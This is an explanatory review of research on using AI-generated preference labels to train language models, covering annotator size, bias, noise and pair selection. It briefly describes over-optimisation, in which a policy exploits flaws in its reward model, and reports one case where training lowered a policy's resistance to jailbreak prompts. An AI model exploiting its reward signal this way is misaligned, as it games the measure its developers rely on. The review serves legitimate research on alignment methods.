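The researchers also had the model explain which summary was better, then added that explanation to the prompt before reading off the probabilities. With the shortest instructions, this raised agreement with human labels from 76.1 to 77.5 per cent on summaries, from 67.8 to 69.1 on helpfulness and from 69.4 to 70.6 on harmlessness. With detailed instructions, it raised agreement slightly on summaries, to 78.0 per cent, and made almost no difference on dialogue.

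Other prompting techniques lowered agreement. Eight worked examples cut agreement on summaries to 69.8 per cent. Sampling 16 explanations at a temperature of 1.0 and averaging the resulting labels gave 72.8 per cent, compared with 78.0 per cent from a single explanation generated without randomness.

### What people thought of the trained policies

Human evaluators ranked the policies' responses to held-out prompts, with three people rating each set and no ties allowed. The baseline was the model before reinforcement learning. Both trained policies wrote longer summaries than the baseline, about 160 characters compared with 132, so Lee and colleagues also estimated the win rates at equal length.

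| Comparison | Summaries | At equal length | Helpful dialogue | At equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI feedback against the baseline | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| Human feedback against the baseline | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| AI feedback against human feedback | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

On the harmlessness task, evaluators judged each response separately. They rated 64 per cent of the baseline's responses harmless, compared with 76 per cent after training with human feedback and 88 per cent after training with AI feedback. The difference between the two kinds of feedback was statistically significant on this task but not on the others.

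The AI labels differed visibly from the human ones, and the reward model trained on them was worse at predicting individual human choices, but it still led to a policy that people liked just as well. On held-out human preferences for summaries, the reward model trained on AI labels picked the human's choice 74.2 per cent of the time, against 79.3 per cent for the one trained on human labels. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 67.8 and 76.0 per cent. Some of the gap arises because the human-trained reward model learned from the same source of labels that supplied the test.

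### A much better annotator, a slightly better policy

Lee and colleagues then trained summarisation policies with the largest and smallest versions of the annotator, keeping the policy size at XS.

| | PaLM 2 L | PaLM 2 S | PaLM 2 XS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label agreement with people | 78.0% | 73.8% | 62.7% |
| Same position chosen in both orders | 18% | 21% | 56% |
| Accuracy of the resulting reward model | 74.2% | – | 66.4% |
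| Policy's win rate against the baseline | 71% | – | 68% |
| The same at equal length | 59% | – | 59% |

People labelling these summaries agreed with one another 73 to 77 per cent of the time. That range describes the dataset in general, whereas the test of PaLM 2 L's label agreement used only pairs on which the human annotator had been highly confident. Those pairs are presumably easier, so the comparison does not show that PaLM 2 L had overtaken people.

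The gap was 15 points in label agreement but only three points in win rate, and the three-point gap was not statistically significant ($p = 0.07$).

PaLM 2 XS showed strong position bias. When each pair of summaries was shown in both orders, it chose the same position both times on 56 per cent of pairs, almost always the second. On those pairs the two runs largely cancel, so a summary can count as the annotator's choice with only 51 or 52 per cent. If these near-ties matched human preferences half the time, XS must have matched them on about 79 per cent of its other pairs. The same calculation gives 84 per cent for L. XS's other pairs are probably easier, so these figures don't show that the two annotators are nearly equal. But under the same assumption, three quarters of XS's wrong labels would be close to 0.5, where they have little effect on training. At the start of training, a label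 of 0.52 pushes the score gap only a twentieth as strongly as a label of 0.9.

The reward model can also average out mistakes that follow no pattern, since it learns from tens of thousands of pairs. The gap between the two reward models was eight points, about half the gap between the labels. (The tests differ slightly, because the held-out pairs for the reward models did not necessarily have confident human labels.)

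At equal length, both policies had a win rate of 59 per cent against the baseline, so a good part of each policy's lead came from writing longer summaries, which even a poor annotator can teach. To choose which saved version of each policy to test, Lee and colleagues took four versions with high rewards, had an off-the-shelf language model compare them with the baseline, and read a dozen examples themselves. This could have compensated for a reward model that made its policy worse late in training.

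None of this shows that the policies were equally good. A three-point difference with a p-value of 0.07 is compatible with a true difference anywhere from about zero to six points. Lee and colleagues also never had people compare the XS-labelled and L-labelled policies directly, and a shared baseline is a crude way to compare two policies that both beat it comfortably.

A smaller experiment did include a direct comparison, with PaLM 2 L as the annotator throughout and only the prompt changed. Label agreement was 76.1 per cent with the short prompt and 78.0 per cent with the detailed prompt with reasoning. People preferred the policy from the detailed prompt 59 per cent of the time, or 55 per cent at equal length. Against the baseline, the same two policies scored 63 and 67 per cent, so a four-point gap on that measure accompanied a fairly clear preference in the direct comparison. The three-point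 gap between the small and large annotators could also hide a clearer preference.

I would not read this as evidence that two points of label agreement matter a lot, because the reward model trained on the better labels was less accurate on held-out human preferences (74.2 per cent against 77.9). Each condition also had only one policy. The recipe with detailed instructions and reasoning won 71 per cent against the baseline in the main experiment and 67 per cent in this one, a larger difference than the one between the small and large annotators.

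How an annotator's judgements train the policy may matter as much as the annotator's size. In direct RLAIF, PaLM 2 XS scored each of the policy's responses from 1 to 10 during training, without a separate reward model. On summaries, this policy beat the baseline 74 per cent of the time, and people preferred it to the policy trained on XS's pairwise labels 60 per cent of the time. Lee and colleagues suggest that a reward model becomes less reliable as the policy's writing drifts away from the reward model's training examples, whereas an annotator scoring fresh responses avoids this problem. On helpful dialogue, the annotator and the starting policy were the same model, and the trained policy still beat the baseline 66 per cent of the time.

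### Why AlpacaFarm made its annotators less reliable

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulator that lets researchers compare training methods cheaply before paying for human data. Its AI labels therefore had to affect training as human labels do, including the ways human labels make a model worse.

A single GPT-4 prompt seemed good enough at first, because it matched the majority of three crowdworkers about two-thirds of the time, as did another crowdworker. But its labels were far more consistent than people's. Dubois and colleagues measured how often a new label differed from the majority of three others from the same source, and found a rate of 0.35 for humans and 0.1 for GPT-4.

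This consistency hid a well-known problem called *over-optimisation*. A reward model is an imperfect copy of what people want, and a policy trained for long enough to maximise its scores starts to exploit the imperfections. With human labels and human evaluators, win rates rose for a while and then fell as the reward kept climbing. With GPT-4 as both annotator and evaluator, they didn't fall. A researcher using that simulator would have concluded that training could safely continue much longer, and that picking the best of 1,024 responses was much better than reinforcement learning. With people, reinforcement learning did better, with a win rate of 55 per cent against 51 per cent for picking the best of 1,024.

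Dubois and colleagues therefore replaced the single annotator with 13, built from different models, prompts and examples, and flipped a quarter of the training labels at random. Over-optimisation reappeared, and it was strongest with both changes, though random flips alone seemed enough to produce some of it. The simulator's ranking of 11 systems closely matched the human ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.98 (0.94 among the systems they had trained themselves).

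The noisy pool of AI annotators imitated people more closely than GPT-4 alone, but its labels were less useful for training. When crowdworkers compared the final policies with an early OpenAI model, the policy trained on the noisy pool's labels won 43 per cent of comparisons, no better than the 44 per cent the model won before this training. The policy trained on GPT-4's consistent labels won 50 per cent, and the one trained on human labels won 55 per cent. GPT-4 alone was therefore the better choice for training a model to use, though it wasn't enough for predicting how a method would behave with human data. Human labels also outperformed AI labels here, which Lee and colleagues did not find.

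The 13 simulated annotators don't represent 13 users, because their disagreements come from prompts, models and randomly flipped labels, whereas some of the disagreement among crowdworkers presumably reflects taste. A simulator that treats all disagreement as noise can reproduce over-optimisation, but it can't be used to find out what each person wanted.

### How often current models agree with people

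Recent agreement figures are no higher than the old ones, but they come from a harder task. In *DSArena* (2026), people submitted data-analysis tasks and voted between two anonymous reports. On 500 of these votes, GPT-5.6 Luna agreed with the user 66.2 per cent of the time, MiMo V2.6 Pro 66.6 per cent and Claude Sonnet 5.5 67.2 per cent. PaLM 2 L, a far less capable model, scored 78 per cent, but on confident choices between two short summaries, which are much easier to predict than votes on two reports averaging 13 pages.

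Some of the disagreement might even count in the models' favour. Users put more weight on figures and page count, while the models put more on tool use and statistical method. In 37 comparisons, the three models agreed that one report was more correct and the other had better figures. They chose the more correct report 68 to 78 per cent of the time, and users chose it 41 per cent of the time. The models judged which report was more correct, so this doesn't prove that users were wrong. But a developer still has to decide whether the labels should predict what users choose or identify the sounder analysis. The decision matters because the models' votes also ranked the competing systems differently, with rank correlations of only 0.46 to 0.64 with the users' ranking.

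In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people and models compared research ideas and could call a tie. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 matched the human's answer 64 and 65 per cent of the time, while two humans matched each other 44 per cent of the time. Both model-human and human-human pairs rarely chose opposite ideas (about 10 per cent of the time or less), so most disagreements were about whether to call a tie.

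A model can agree with people more than they agree with one another, and so seem superhuman, just by picking popular answers. Suppose each person picks the generally popular answer 80 per cent of the time and otherwise follows a personal quirk. Two people will then match on 68 per cent of pairs ($0.8^2 + 0.2^2$). An annotator that always picks the popular answer will match each person on 80 per cent of pairs and the majority vote of three people on about 90 per cent. It therefore scores higher on this measure than any human, without using any information about individual preferences. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) reports a similar problem on coding tasks, where pooling the labels of raters who disagree often makes models appear to match or surpass humans.

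Language models' accuracy drops close to chance on purely subjective choices. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested 14 language models on writing preferences, and they averaged 53.9 per cent. Reward models, which are trained to predict preferences, averaged 58.2 per cent, although most were far smaller.

A second AI opinion also provides little check. The two models that compared research ideas agreed with each other 82 per cent of the time, far more often than either agreed with people. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) found that newer models agree with human readers more than older ones do, but that agreement between models started higher and has risen at a similar rate. On its measure of excess agreement, the best model scored 0.047 with readers, about the same as readers scored with one another (0.040), while two models from 2026 scored 0.178 with each other.

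### Does a larger annotator still agree more?

Within one family of models, it usually does. He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Advantage Regression*, repeated the measurement of label agreement on 1,000 pairs from each of the same three tasks. They asked for labels in two ways, by having the annotator compare the two responses and by having it score each one separately. These are the results for summaries:

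| Annotator | Comparing | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 65.7% | 67.3% |
| Qwen2 72B | 71.4% | 75.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 61.0% | 61.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 58.1% | 73.7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 72.8% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4 | 72.9% | 76.1% |

Making Qwen2 ten times larger improved its results by about six points when it compared responses and eight when it scored them. Size made less difference across model families. Llama 3.1 405B is more than five times the size of Qwen2 72B but was only one to four points better. The method of asking could matter more than model size. Llama 3 70B gained 16 points by scoring instead of comparing, and without that change it would have looked worse than the 8B version. On harmlessness, GPT-4 rose from 55.6 to 79.1 per cent.

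Model size matters less when people's preferences are either obvious or nearly split. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), two sizes of Gemma 4 compared the quality of arguments that crowdworkers had rated. Where people strongly preferred one argument, the 4B model agreed with them on 93.3 per cent of the pairs it resolved and the 31B model on 95.0 per cent. Where people were almost evenly divided, the figures were 55.0 and 57.1 per cent. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compared 54 models with human annotators who agreed closely with one another (a kappa of 0.80), and half of the models reached its top tier. Size did not determine the models' order, as OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b had a kappa of 0.765 and the much larger gpt-oss-120b 0.756.

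Dedicated reward models also improve with size on some kinds of preference but not others. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that agreement with human judgement rose from 71.0 per cent at 1.7 billion parameters to 75.6 per cent at 4 billion and 81.2 per cent at 8 billion, though the largest model came from a different model family. *WorldPM* (2025) trained preference models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 million comparisons from public forums. Larger models were better at spotting deceptive features and at questions with definite answers, but results on subjective preferences showed no trend with size.

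Whether AI labels can replace human labels can also depend on which people supplied the human labels. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) tested annotator models of different sizes on 1,600 summaries, each rated by three experts and five crowdworkers. As the annotator grew from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, its correlation with the experts' average rating rose from 0.13 to 0.55, with a dip at 3 billion. Its correlation with the crowdworkers' average never exceeded 0.06. Each crowdworker's ratings predicted the others' fairly well (0.62), so the crowdworkers weren't answering at random, but the experts' ratings predicted theirs no better than the model's did. The experts had seen one another's ratings before settling on their own and the crowdworkers had not, so the difference between the groups' ratings may come from procedure as well as taste.

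Position bias, which badly affected PaLM 2 XS, persists in much larger models. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked people and eight leading models where an advertisement should appear in a chatbot's answer. The choices were close because the candidates differed almost only in where the advertisement appeared. Even the most stable models changed about a quarter of their decisions when the order of the candidates was swapped. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, fine-tuned on the human answers, predicted people's choices better than all eight.

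### From better labels to better policies

Public leaderboards for reward models often measure something other than agreement with people. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) deliberately tests correctness. In most of its six domains, the annotator must pick the one right response out of four, so guessing would score 25 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5 and Claude Opus 4 76.5, while a Skywork reward model built on an 8B Llama scored 84.1. In the team's own training runs, larger reward models did better. These scores measure whether a model can recognise factual errors and failures to follow instructions, which is useful in an annotator, but they don't measure taste.

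Malik and colleagues also checked whether reward models with higher scores led to better results. When reward models were used to pick the best of 16 responses, their scores correlated strongly with the results (0.87 across 113 reward models). Higher scores mattered much less in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same policy with 17 reward models, starting from an average of 54.1 on a set of standard tests. Reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 raised that average to about 60. The main exceptions were reward models built from a different base model than the policy or trained on different prompts, which often helped much less despite high scores. This resembles the result of Lee and colleagues, who found that a clear difference between annotators nearly vanished from the policies, though they used human evaluators rather than automatic tests.

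A larger annotator can still produce a better policy. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories, using annotators of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to label fresh pairs throughout training. For a policy of 4 billion parameters, the largest annotator, more than three times the policy's size, worked best. An annotator's accuracy predicted the policy's quality less well than its size did. Annotators that reasoned before answering were more accurate on a fixed test, yet they produced the lower-rated policy in seven of eight matched settings. In another experiment, an annotator that was 79.2 per cent accurate trained a better policy than a later version of itself that was 82.3 per cent accurate.

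The evaluator in these experiments was a 32B model trained on votes on Reddit stories, from the same Qwen3 family as the annotators and the policies. It is unknown whether human readers would see the same improvement. In one setting, 94 per cent of the stories from the policy's highest-rated version opened with the same line. An evaluator that compares two stories at a time may never detect this repetition.

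## When does a weaker annotator work as well as a stronger one?

Lee and colleagues found that people liked the policies trained with the smallest and largest annotators they tested almost equally, even though the smallest agreed with people on 62.7 per cent of summaries and the largest on 78.0 per cent. The harm from wrong labels depends both on how many there are and on whether the mistakes are random or all lean the same way.

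### Random mistakes

Suppose a share $p$ of people prefer response A to response B. An annotator copies the choice of a randomly picked person but flips it with probability $e$, whatever the pair. It then chooses A with probability

$$q = p(1-e) + (1-p)e = \tfrac12 + (1-2e)\left(p - \tfrac12\right)$$

The flips pull $q$ towards one half. If 70 per cent of people prefer A, an annotator with $e = 0.22$ chooses A 61 per cent of the time, and one with $e = 0.373$ chooses it 55 per cent of the time. Both still rank A first, as does any annotator with $e$ below one half, but at one half the labels contain no information.

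The weaker preference takes more labels to detect. With $n$ labels, the standard error of the estimate of $q$ is at most $1/(2\sqrt{n})$. For $q$ to stand two standard errors clear of one half, the developer needs about

$$n = \frac{1}{(1-2e)^2\left(p-\tfrac12\right)^2}$$

labels. With $p = 0.7$, that is 25 labels from an annotator that never flips, 80 at $e = 0.22$ and 390 at $e = 0.373$. These two error rates correspond to 78.0 and 62.7 per cent agreement, and the ratio between them is $(0.56/0.254)^2 \approx 4.9$ for any $p$. If all the disagreement were random, about 4.9 times as many labels would make up for using the smaller annotator. That could be a good bargain, since a small model's labels may cost much less than a fifth as much.

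Human labels contain mistakes too, so 78.0 per cent agreement doesn't mean that 22 per cent of the annotator's labels are wrong. The human mistakes don't affect the ratio if they occur at a rate $h$, independently of the annotator's mistakes. Agreement $a$ then satisfies $2a - 1 = (1-2e)(1-2h)$, and the factor $1-2h$ cancels because it is the same for both annotators.

Other simplifications matter more. Real annotators make more mistakes on close comparisons than on easy ones. A model that labels the same pair a hundred times will also mostly give the same answer, so the extra labels have to come from new pairs, and the reward model has to generalise across pairs.

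Position bias, such as always favouring the second response, is a systematic mistake. But if the developer shuffles the order of the responses, the bias favours good and bad ones equally often, so it acts much like random flipping.

### Systematic mistakes

Now suppose that people value response $y$ to prompt $x$ at $r(x, y)$, but the annotator adds a bias $b(x, y)$, for example a bonus for length. In the Bradley–Terry formula, the annotator chooses A over B with probability

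$$\sigma\big(r(x, A) - r(x, B) + b(x, A) - b(x, B)\big)$$

Collecting more labels makes the estimate of this probability more precise but doesn't change the probability itself. The reward model therefore converges on $r + b$ instead of $r$, and it ranks two responses in the wrong order whenever their difference in bias is larger than their difference in value and has the opposite sign.

Suppose people value a brief answer at 1.0 and a detailed one at 0.6. The detailed answer is 300 words longer, and the annotator adds 0.2 for every extra 100 words, so it scores the detailed answer at 1.2. People choose the brief answer 60 per cent of the time ($\sigma(0.4)$), while the annotator chooses it 45 per cent of the time ($\sigma(-0.2)$). Collecting more labels from this annotator would give a more precise estimate of the 45 per cent but would not correct its bias towards length.

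Training can then magnify the error. The best policy under the usual objective multiplies the reference model's odds by $\exp(\text{score gap}/\beta)$. With $\beta = 0.1$, unbiased scores would multiply the odds of the brief answer over the detailed one by 55, but the biased scores divide them by about seven.

Preference training can push a model far beyond both responses in a pair, because the model learns from the difference between them. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) started with Llama 3.2 3B, which averaged 5.9 bold section headings per response. They trained it with DPO on pairs in which the preferred response had three headings and the rejected one had two. The trained model wrote 81 headings per response, with nearly every word starting a new one. When both responses had three headings, the average hardly changed from 5.9. Supervised fine-tuning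 on the three-heading responses lowered it to 4.4, because the model was only imitating them.

Label agreement doesn't distinguish random mistakes from systematic ones. Two annotators can both match people on 80 per cent of pairs even though one makes scattered errors and the other errs only when the worse response is longer. A stronger annotator will often make fewer random mistakes, but it isn't necessarily less biased. A developer can compensate for random mistakes by buying more labels, whereas a stronger annotator helps with bias only if it doesn't share that bias.

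### Two sets of labels with the same agreement

Tao and Li (2024), in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, tested an extremely weak annotator, OPT-125M. This 2022 model has 125 million parameters, which was tiny even then. They used about 100,000 preference pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They trained the annotator on the human labels for one part of the data, had it label the rest, and then trained a larger policy on its labels with DPO. For comparison, they trained the same policy on the human labels for the same pairs. A reward model built on Mistral 7B evaluated the results.

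OPT-125M agreed with the human labels on only 60.6 per cent of pairs. To find out whether its mistakes were random, Tao and Li also flipped 39.4 per cent of the human labels at random, which gave the same agreement. These are the scores for a policy with 1.3 billion parameters, which scored about 2.2 before any fine-tuning:

| Training labels | Agreement with human labels | Policy's score |
|---|---|---|
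| Human | 100% | 4.63 |
| OPT-125M | 60.6% | 4.84 |
| Human, with random flips | 60.6% | 3.91 |
| OPT-125M, only where it disagreed with people | 0% | 4.01 |
| Human, only the flipped labels | 0% | 1.53 |

Over five more random splits of the data, OPT-125M's labels averaged 4.81 and human labels 4.67, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 also preferred each policy about half the time when it compared their responses to 100 prompts. These results suggest that the weak annotator matched human labels, but they don't show that it beat them.

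The random flips did less harm than expected from the arithmetic alone. At 60.6 per cent agreement, the developer needs 22 times as many labels as with no flips, yet the policy still improved 70 per cent as much as it did with clean human labels. Some of that improvement came from supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses, which depends less on the labels being right.

OPT-125M's mistakes did much less harm than the random ones. Even a policy trained only on labels that contradicted human labels improved a good deal. The evaluator agreed with OPT-125M on 44.3 per cent of these disagreements, which suggests that many were close calls and some were human errors. When Tao and Li had GPT-4 judge such pairs ten times each, on average only 66 per cent of its verdicts matched the majority verdict for that pair, compared with 84 per cent for pairs where OPT-125M and people agreed.

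But the evaluator may share some of OPT-125M's preferences. In one case where OPT-125M and the human disagreed, the user had asked which vegetables offer the most health benefits. OPT-125M chose an answer that listed kale, broccoli, cauliflower and cabbage, while the human chose a response that asked whether the user meant health benefits or nutrients. The evaluator scored the list 6.82 and the question 3.25. Most people probably want the list, but OPT-125M's label is wrong for anyone who likes an assistant to check what they mean.

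### Training an annotator instead of prompting it

Tao and Li also compared annotators of very different sizes. They trained OPT-125M, OPT-1.3B and Llama 3 8B on the human labels in the same way, and gave GPT-4 a prompt like the one Lee and colleagues had used. Each model then labelled pairs for the 1.3-billion-parameter policy. The three trained annotators did about equally well, and OPT-125M's labels led to a better policy than GPT-4's.

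OPT-125M was far smaller than GPT-4, but it had learned from thousands of choices by the same group of crowdworkers whose preferences it then had to predict. GPT-4 had only general instructions. The comparison is good evidence for training an annotator on relevant human labels, but it is little help in judging what GPT-4 could have done with the same training.

A cleaner comparison of size comes from Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*. They trained four sizes of Qwen2.5 on human preferences and measured their agreement with held-out human labels:

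| Annotator | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 63.5% | 63.2% | 60.7% | 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 65.9% | 64.7% | 61.0% | 63.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 66.6% | 65.3% | 61.6% | 64.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 67.1% | 67.2% | 62.9% | 65.7% |

Making the annotator 14 times larger raised agreement by only 3.2 points. If the mistakes were random, the smallest model would need about 1.6 times as many labels as the largest.

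The training method mattered more. Tao and Li trained their annotator as a policy, with supervised fine-tuning and then DPO, and inferred its preferences from the probabilities it gave to each response. Afzali and colleagues instead trained theirs as an ordinary reward model. With annotators of 125 million and half a billion parameters, average agreement was 64.8 per cent for the reward models and 54.9 per cent for the policies. By the same arithmetic, that gain is equivalent to having about nine times as many labels.

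A small trained annotator needs human labels to learn from, which gives a stronger, prompted one a clear advantage. When OPT-125M learned helpfulness and harmlessness together, it reached only 56.7 per cent agreement with about 7,000 human labels and 61.9 per cent with about 21,000. The median annotator in the Community Alignment dataset made 67 comparisons, far too few to train such a model from scratch on one person's choices. For a new task or a new user, prompting a strong model with a good description of what is wanted may be the only realistic choice.

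The annotator also has to be trained on the right labels. In another experiment, Afzali and colleagues trained the annotator on different mixtures of helpfulness and harmlessness labels, then had it label the same balanced set of pairs. The policy trained on its labels scored 67.1 on helpfulness when four-fifths of the annotator's training labels were about helpfulness, and 60.5 when one-fifth were. This bias, $b$ in the formula above, came from the training data, so a larger annotator trained on the same mixture would presumably have a similar problem.

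### Keeping the labels the annotator is sure of

A weak annotator is often right on easy pairs, so a developer can give those more influence. If the annotator scores the preferred response $s_w$ and the other $s_l$, Afzali and colleagues define its confidence as

$$C = 2\big(\sigma(s_w - s_l) - \tfrac12\big)$$

which is 0 when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as they move apart. They first tried keeping only the pairs with the highest confidence. OPT-125M labelled pairs for a policy with 1.3 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 0.5B did so for one with 7 billion. The scores below are the share of prompts on which a separate reward model preferred the trained policy's response to that of its starting model, averaged over three test sets:

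| Labels | OPT-1.3B policy | Qwen2.5 7B policy |
|---|---|---|
| Human, all pairs | 65.7% | 60.4% |
| Weak annotator, all pairs | 66.7% | 60.8% |
| Weak annotator, most confident half | 67.8% | 64.0% |
| Weak annotator, most confident 30% | 70.0% | 66.9% |

Fewer labels gave a better policy. Afzali and colleagues then improved on this by keeping every pair and multiplying its loss by $C$ instead of choosing a cut-off. With human labels on 30 per cent of the data, this method averaged 70.6 per cent for the 7B policy over four test sets, compared with 65.1 per cent when all the data had human labels.

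This result may be due more to the choice of pairs than to the quality of the labels. The comparison doesn't include a control trained on human labels for the same confident pairs. Tao and Li ran an experiment close to that control, training one policy on the pairs where OPT-125M agreed with people and another on an equal number of randomly chosen human-labelled pairs. All the labels in both sets therefore matched the human ones. The first policy scored 4.78 and the second 4.57, so selecting easier pairs may help even when the labels are no better, though the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

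Another weakness of Afzali and colleagues' scores is that each policy began with supervised fine-tuning on the responses its own annotator preferred. If a weak annotator picked worse responses, its policy may have had an easier starting model to beat. The weighted method also had higher GPT-4 win rates in most settings, but most results come from a single training run.

Weighting labels by the annotator's confidence can't correct a systematic mistake, because the annotator may be confident in it. When Afzali and colleagues added deliberately mislabelled harmful examples to the annotator's training data, the policy's harmlessness score fell from 69.3 to 65.1 per cent as the share of these examples rose from 5 to 20 per cent, despite the weighting. A stronger annotator that had not learned from those labels would help more here than a better filter.

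Confidence weighting can also remove information that personalisation needs. In one pair of responses to the question "What are some good Pixar films?", the first recommended *Finding Nemo* and *Ratatouille*. The second suggested *Toy Story* and *Wall-E*, among others, and asked what the user liked doing with their kids. OPT-125M's confidence was 0.016, so this pair would have less than 2 per cent of its normal weight in training. The low weight makes sense for a policy meant to please people on average, but users may differ on pairs like this. A stronger annotator that knew something about the user might be able to label the pair.

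### Pairs that hardly need an annotator

In the formula for the number of labels, the gap in people's preferences, $p - \tfrac12$, matters as much as the annotator's accuracy. If a developer swaps pairs on which 60 per cent of people agree for pairs on which 90 per cent agree, the gap grows from 0.1 to 0.4. The number of labels needed then falls by a factor of 16, compared with a factor of 4.9 from upgrading the annotator. The annotator will probably also make fewer mistakes on the new pairs.

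Geng and colleagues took this idea further by removing the annotator altogether. They started from Tülu 3, an open training recipe in which models of up to 72 billion parameters responded to about 270,000 prompts and GPT-4o scored the responses, at a cost of around $10,000. In the new version, Qwen2.5 3B and Qwen2.5 1.5B each wrote one response to each prompt, and the larger model's response always counted as preferred, without any person or model comparing the two.

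The policy was an 8B model that averaged 57.2 on 11 standard tests before preference training. Training on the new pairs raised the average to 63.4, and training on the original Tülu 3 data raised it to 63.0. Geng and colleagues then had GPT-4o, a far more capable annotator, relabel the small models' pairs. It chose the larger model's response 80.5 per cent of the time, and training on its labels made almost no difference, giving an average of 62.9.

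The one clear exception was AlpacaEval 2, where the policy trained on GPT-4o's labels did worse than the one trained with the size rule, which scored 36.1. Geng and colleagues think this was because language models acting as annotators tend to favour longer responses. The GPT-4o-trained policy's responses were about 200 characters longer, and AlpacaEval 2 penalises length. With the size rule, the preferred responses were slightly shorter on average than the rejected ones, so training was less likely to make the policy's responses longer. If this explanation is right, the stronger annotator had the more harmful bias.

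The choice of annotator mattered on AlpacaEval 2, and that exception should count for more than one test in 11 because it is the only test in which an evaluator picks the response it prefers. The others mostly measure mathematics, coding, knowledge and the ability to follow exact instructions. The 80.5 per cent figure is for agreement with GPT-4o, not with people. The size rule ignores the content and the user, so it would give every user the same label.

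### Why a weak teacher and a weaker one can help

It may seem odd that two models, neither better than the policy overall, could improve it. Geng and colleagues give a proof for a much simpler case. Each model is a direction in a high-dimensional space, the right answers correspond to a direction $\theta^*$, and a model is more accurate the closer it points to $\theta^*$. A better teacher $\theta_c$ and a worse one $\theta_r$ both label random examples, and the student learns to prefer the better teacher's labels. On average, each step moves the student along

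$$\frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert} - \frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert}$$

The subtraction cancels any error the two teachers share. The result points partly towards $\theta^*$, because the better teacher is closer to it. The errors the teachers don't share remain, but with enough dimensions these are nearly at right angles to the student's errors and do little harm. In one worked case, the student is 80 per cent accurate and the teachers are 70 and 60 per cent accurate. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90 per cent of such pairs of teachers improve the student.

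This result depends on the teachers' errors being random. If larger models are consistently worse in some respect, the subtraction keeps that error and training reinforces it. Geng and colleagues may have found an example in *jailbreaks*, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training. Qwen2.5 3B resisted them less well than Qwen2.5 1.5B did (58 against 71 per cent on average). The policy's resistance fell from 90 to 75 per cent after it was trained to prefer the 3B model's responses. Training on Tülu 3's original data also lowered it, to 79 per cent, so the training prompts were probably part of the cause. An annotator that could recognise unsafe responses would be worth paying for here.

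### Good pairs for a policy, poor pairs for a reward model

Geng and colleagues also made 21 datasets, one from each pairing of seven Qwen2.5 models. Policies generally improved as the quality gap between the two responses grew, but gaps wider than about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale brought no further benefit.

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, compared ways of selecting pairs on a larger scale. Thirty models wrote responses to each prompt, and a selection rule picked two of them. A language model then scored both for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions, and the higher score won. One rule, based on the work of Geng and colleagues, needed no annotator and always preferred Qwen3 32B to Qwen3 0.6B. From each dataset, Melikidze and colleagues trained an 8B policy with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table gives the gains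 over the starting model in percentage points, with the policy's averaged over four tests:

| Rule for picking the pair | Policy | Reward model on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two responses at random | +4.6 | +27.8 |
| Two responses that both look good | +2.3 | +22.4 |
| The pair with the most uncertain outcome | +1.6 | +29.7 |
| One response that looks good and one that looks bad | +12.7 | +31.2 |
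| Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B, with no annotator | +13.7 | +10.0 |

With the same annotator, the policy gained from 1.6 to 12.7 points depending on the choice of response pairs. Training on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs that each matched a promising response with a poor one produced a better policy than training on 60,000 random pairs.

The dataset made without an annotator produced the best policy but by far the worst reward model, while random pairs produced a much better reward model and a much worse policy. So a developer can't judge preference data for DPO by the benchmark score of a reward model trained on it. These reward models weren't used to train the policies, so the mismatch didn't come from training a policy against a flawed reward model that scored well.

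Melikidze and colleagues attribute the poor reward model to a lack of variety, since every pair came from the same two models. A reward model has to score many kinds of response, and it learns little from "32B beats 0.6B" about how two good ones differ. The size rule also did much worse when they replaced DPO with IPO or SimPO, two other ways of training on preference pairs. The rule is a cheap option for DPO on common tasks. When the two responses are about equally good, or the larger model isn't reliably better, an annotator has to read and compare them, and a more capable one is more likely to be worth its cost.

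### Larger policies and newer responses

A small policy may also hide the difference between annotators. Tao and Li compared OPT-125M with GPT-4 using a policy with only 1.3 billion parameters. If the policy couldn't write subtle, well-judged responses, labels that rewarded them would have done little to improve it.

Geng and colleagues saw something similar with much better responses. Training on two of their 21 datasets made the 8B policy worse. In both datasets, the preferred response came from a 72B model and the rejected one from a 32B or 14B model. The probability of both responses fell during training. They suggest that this is especially harmful when both responses are much better than anything the policy writes, because the policy is learning to avoid good behaviour. Judging precisely which of the two responses was better would not have solved that problem.

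Results from Afzali and colleagues suggest that a weak annotator's advantage over human labels may shrink as the policy grows. On the combined helpfulness and harmlessness data, their confidence-weighted labels from Qwen2.5 0.5B beat human labels by 9.9 points for a policy of 1.5 billion parameters. The lead was 7.3 points at 3 billion, 4.1 at 7 billion and 1.8 at 14 billion. The trend may not continue, since the OPT models showed no steady decline on the same data and 14 billion parameters is small compared with leading models. But it is a reason for a developer with a large policy to test a tiny annotator before relying on it.

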